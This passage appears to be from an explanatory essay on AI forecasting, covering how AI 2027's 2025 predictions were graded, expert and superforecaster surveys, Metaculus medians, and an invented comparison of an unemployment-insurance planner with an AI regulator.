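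*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its own forecasters to grade them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table compares some of the predictions with what happened, and includes results from an AI Digest survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems.

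| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey: best score on the same test, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI Digest survey: combined revenue of leading AI companies | About half the actual figure | – |

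The 65% figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its results. It averaged across categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. The average across individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. There are two figures for the growth of METR's time horizons, 1.04 and 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the model behind it.

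The forecasters updated their dates by assuming 65% of the pace of progress in *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to about mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

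This calculation assumes that the acceleration will happen and estimates only its date. For the period before 2027, the scenario describes better coding agents, rising revenue and a world where most people work much as before. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". Accuracy about the early part of the scenario is therefore only weak evidence for the later part.

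The most relevant measure for the later part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and this was well behind the forecast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was similar to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, mainly because it had overestimated the starting level, not because the speedup failed to grow. It also found that AI helped a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. One reader replied that the result could easily be an underestimate, because the speedup matters so much to the forecast and the data are so poor. Another noted that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems share their developers' goals.

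More recent figures are closer to the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading company earns $55 billion a year in 2026, and OpenAI's reported recurring revenue passed that. The scenario also has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Anthropic said in August that its research had not yet doubled in speed, which is compatible with a 1.9-fold speedup but also with a much smaller one.

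Other forecasts from the same camp have mixed records. The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2027. A two-year scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology as eerily accurate, but say his predictions about its social effects mostly went in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo agreed with this assessment.

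His record supports the view, which both camps might share, that forecasters can sometimes predict technology several years ahead by following a few trends, but that social effects are harder to predict because they depend on what millions of people decide to do. This doesn't mean anyone can predict an intelligence explosion, because the trends before it wouldn't show how strong the feedback would become.

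### What do panels and forecasting platforms expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys experts and *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are late partly because the definition requires AI to outperform the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

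In a 2025 pilot study, FRI also asked directly about acceleration. Experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, and superforecasters gave 8%. These probabilities are low, but high enough to matter to a government.

Both groups may be too cautious. FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But experts don't always underestimate AI. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, though they greatly underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes that survey as tracking something like the *AI 2027* worldview, so it may have attracted people who already expected rapid progress.

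Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. In October 2025, Cunningham found it odd that its forecasters expected AI capabilities to improve rapidly but economic variables, such as the share of adults in the labour force, to change little even over a hundred years. The median forecast for the date of the first general AI system was mid-2030 in February 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, which still leaves almost all of those hundred years for AI to affect the economy.

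This pattern could be coherent for a decade or two if AI spreads slowly. The first general AI system might cost too much to replace many workers, and Metaculus requires only that someone build it and show that it passes certain tests. But slow diffusion can't easily explain a century of small effects, because electricity and computers both spread through rich countries much faster.

A better explanation, which Cunningham also considers, is that smooth forecasts hide uncertainty and disagreement. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will cut the share of adults in the labour force from 84% to 40%, and a 60% chance that nothing will change. Her median forecast is 84%, the same as if she expected no effect, although her average is 66%. Disagreement can distort a group's medians in the same way. If 55 of 100 people expect general AI by 2035, but only 40 of them expect it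 to displace many workers by then, the medians will show general AI arriving and employment staying flat. Only 15 people expect that combination. Up to 60 expect little displacement for any reason, and the medians don't show how many of them also expect general AI.

Platforms could test whether forecasts are coherent by asking the same people to forecast employment in 2045 both if general AI arrives by 2035 and if it doesn't. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends such conditional questions because they show decision-makers how their choices could change the outcome. Without answers to these questions, the flat Metaculus forecasts are poor evidence that people expect AI to have small effects.

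### Two planners and one capability path

An invented example with two planners shows how much the choice of framing matters. One runs unemployment insurance for a US state, and the other regulates AI companies. Unlike real planners, both know in advance that AI will develop as follows.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can complete software projects that take people several weeks |
| 12 | AI does more than half of the research at a leading AI company |
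| 18 | Research at that company becomes three times as fast |
| 24 | Insurers and banks start to lay off office staff |

The insurance planner needs to know how many people will claim, for how long, and how much they will receive. Suppose the layoffs cost 50,000 people their jobs each year, each claims for 26 weeks, and the benefit is $400 a week. The extra cost is

50,000 × 26 × $400 = $520 million a year.

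She has two years' warning from month 0. Even if she ignores AI research, she may see the layoffs coming several months ahead in adoption surveys and hiring data. If she expects only half as many layoffs as occur, the state must raise another $260 million a year, perhaps by borrowing. If she expects too many, employers pay too much payroll tax for a while, which makes workers more expensive and could encourage some firms to automate. Both mistakes hurt people, but the state can correct them in the next budget.

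Her forecast could be accurate and still miss displacement. If firms mainly stopped recruiting, as the payroll data suggest they have in exposed occupations, claims might hardly rise, because graduates who can't get hired usually can't claim. A planner responsible for helping young people would need to track hiring instead.

The regulator needs to know how much of the research AI does, how fast the research is going, how much computing power the company gives its AI systems, and whether those systems stay within their instructions. Suppose he needs 12 months to write a safety rule and hire people to enforce it. If he starts when research speeds up in month 18, the rule takes effect in month 30. By then, the company has made as much progress since the speed-up as it would have made in three years at the old rate. If he starts in month 12, when AI does half the research, the rule takes effect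 in month 24, after the equivalent of 18 months' progress at the old rate. Of these three starting dates, only month 0 lets him have the rule ready before research speeds up.

But AI that can complete long software projects may never speed up research very much, because experiments also need chips and good judgement, so a regulator who acts in month 0 will sometimes impose unnecessary costs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much preparing costs and how much loss it would prevent. If preparing costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units, he should prepare whenever the chance of an acceleration is above 5%. Both the superforecasters' 8% and the experts' 20% exceed that, so he doesn't need to know which group is right. If preparing would prevent a loss of only three units, the threshold would be 33%, and neither forecast would justify it.

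| | Insurance planner | Regulator of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| What to forecast | Layoffs, hiring, length of claims, wages | AI's share of research, research speed, computing power, incidents |
| Warning after month 0 | 24 months until layoffs | 18 months until research speeds up |
| Cost of acting too early | Unnecessary payroll tax | Delayed products and wasted compliance work |
| Cost of acting too late | Borrowing or benefit cuts | Dangerous systems in use before any rule applies |
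| Can they correct a mistake? | Usually, in the next budget | Perhaps not |

The regulator therefore needs forecasts of research feedback more than the planner does, because he has less time and may not get a second chance. Diffusion is the better starting point for the planner if she is setting next year's budget. If she is redesigning a tax system that has to last until 2040, she can't assume that AI will keep improving at today's rate, so she also needs the regulator's forecast. He may also need part of hers, because sales to insurers and banks help pay for the chips that AI companies use for research.
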